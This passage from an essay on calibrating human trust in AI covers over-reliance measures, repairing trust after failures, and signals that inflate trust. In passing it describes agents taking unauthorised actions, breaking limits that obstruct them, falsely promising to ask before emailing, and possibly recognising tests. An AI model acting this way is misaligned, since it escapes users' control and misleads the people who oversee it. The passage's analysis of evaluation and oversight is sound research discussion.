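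Vasconcelos and colleagues measure over-reliance more simply, as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. In the example, the AI is wrong 20 times. If the woman makes the same mistake as the AI on the 10 questions they both get wrong, she accepts 16 of its 20 wrong answers, or 80%. The other measure gives only 60%, because it counts only the questions she had first answered correctly. The simpler measure doesn't require her to answer before seeing the advice, a step that could change how she treats it, but it can't distinguish being misled by the AI from making the same mistake independently.

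Both measures suit an AI that gives advice, because the user can accept or reject each piece. An agent that acts for the user may take 200 steps without offering her a choice. If one of those steps deletes her only copy of a document, she has let through 199 good steps and one disastrous one, and a rate that counts every step equally barely reflects the loss. A step can also be correct but unauthorised, which is how the OpenClaw students felt about the email.

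For agents, researchers could instead count how many authorised actions a user lets through and how many unauthorised ones she stops before they take effect, weighting each action by the harm it would do. They would also need to measure the time she spends supervising, because someone who checks everything could score perfectly on both measures while saving no effort by delegating.

### Repairing trust after a failure

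After a failure of skill, later successes are good evidence. Under the count rule, the passenger whose estimate fell from 0.80 to 0.73 after one failure needs four successes in a row to bring it back to 0.80.

Suppose a user applies the same rule, from the same starting point, to how often an agent respects limits that get in its way, and the agent breaks one. She again needs four good results for her trust to recover, but only tasks in which a limit gets in the way count. If that happens in one task out of 20, she will need about 80 tasks. Trust in an agent's integrity should therefore recover much more slowly than trust in its skill, even if the user holds no grudge. Deliberate tests could speed up the recovery, provided that the agent doesn't recognise them.

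Her overall trust rating might recover sooner, because she sees the agent succeed many times in the meantime. If she treats those successes as evidence that it now respects her limits, she will restore its permissions too early.

What a robot says after a failure may also affect how much people trust it. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo et al., 2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. The robot presented this as a failure of either competence or integrity, and then either apologised or denied responsibility. People were most likely to retaliate when it presented the failure as one of integrity and denied responsibility. Retaliating in a game differs from refusing to delegate, though, and an apology doesn't make a robot more skilful or honest. A better repair would be a change that the user can check, such as a new limit on what the robot can do.

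People may also confuse failures of capability with failures of intention. In the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, when a robot failed to lift a block, people lost trust in its purpose as well as its performance. Movements like those designed by Kwon and colleagues might prevent some of this loss of trust by making it obvious that the robot was trying to do the job.

### When trust rises without better conduct

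Companies can use many of the same methods to make people trust a system that hasn't improved. The robot that raised its elbow seemed more trustworthy, although it never lifted the cup. A friendly manner can also raise trust without improving the system. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided describing their AI as if it were a person because earlier research had linked such descriptions to higher trust. The language models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer made more mistakes.

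Users' preferences are a poor guide to which designs help them rely on AI appropriately. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on designs that made people think harder before they accepted an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for its explanation. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably have dropped the most helpful ones.

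Researchers can test whether a signal misleads people by attaching it to both good and bad systems. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and people accept 70% of the answers from each. The researchers then try two styles of explanation with each system.

| | Answers accepted from the better AI | Answers accepted from the worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% |
| First style | 85% | 85% |
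| Second style | 85% | 55% |

The first style raises average acceptance by 15 points, so a company that wanted more trust would choose it, but it doesn't help people tell the two systems apart. The second style leaves average acceptance at 70% and is much more useful.

Signals that are hard to fake should do better in such a test. A company can give any system a friendly voice, but the highlighted path to a wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere. Claims about intention should be judged the same way. A company can easily add an on-screen promise that an agent will always ask before sending an email, even if the agent doesn't ask. The promise is worth believing once independent testers have given the agent many chances to send something without asking, in what looked like ordinary work, and it has asked every time.
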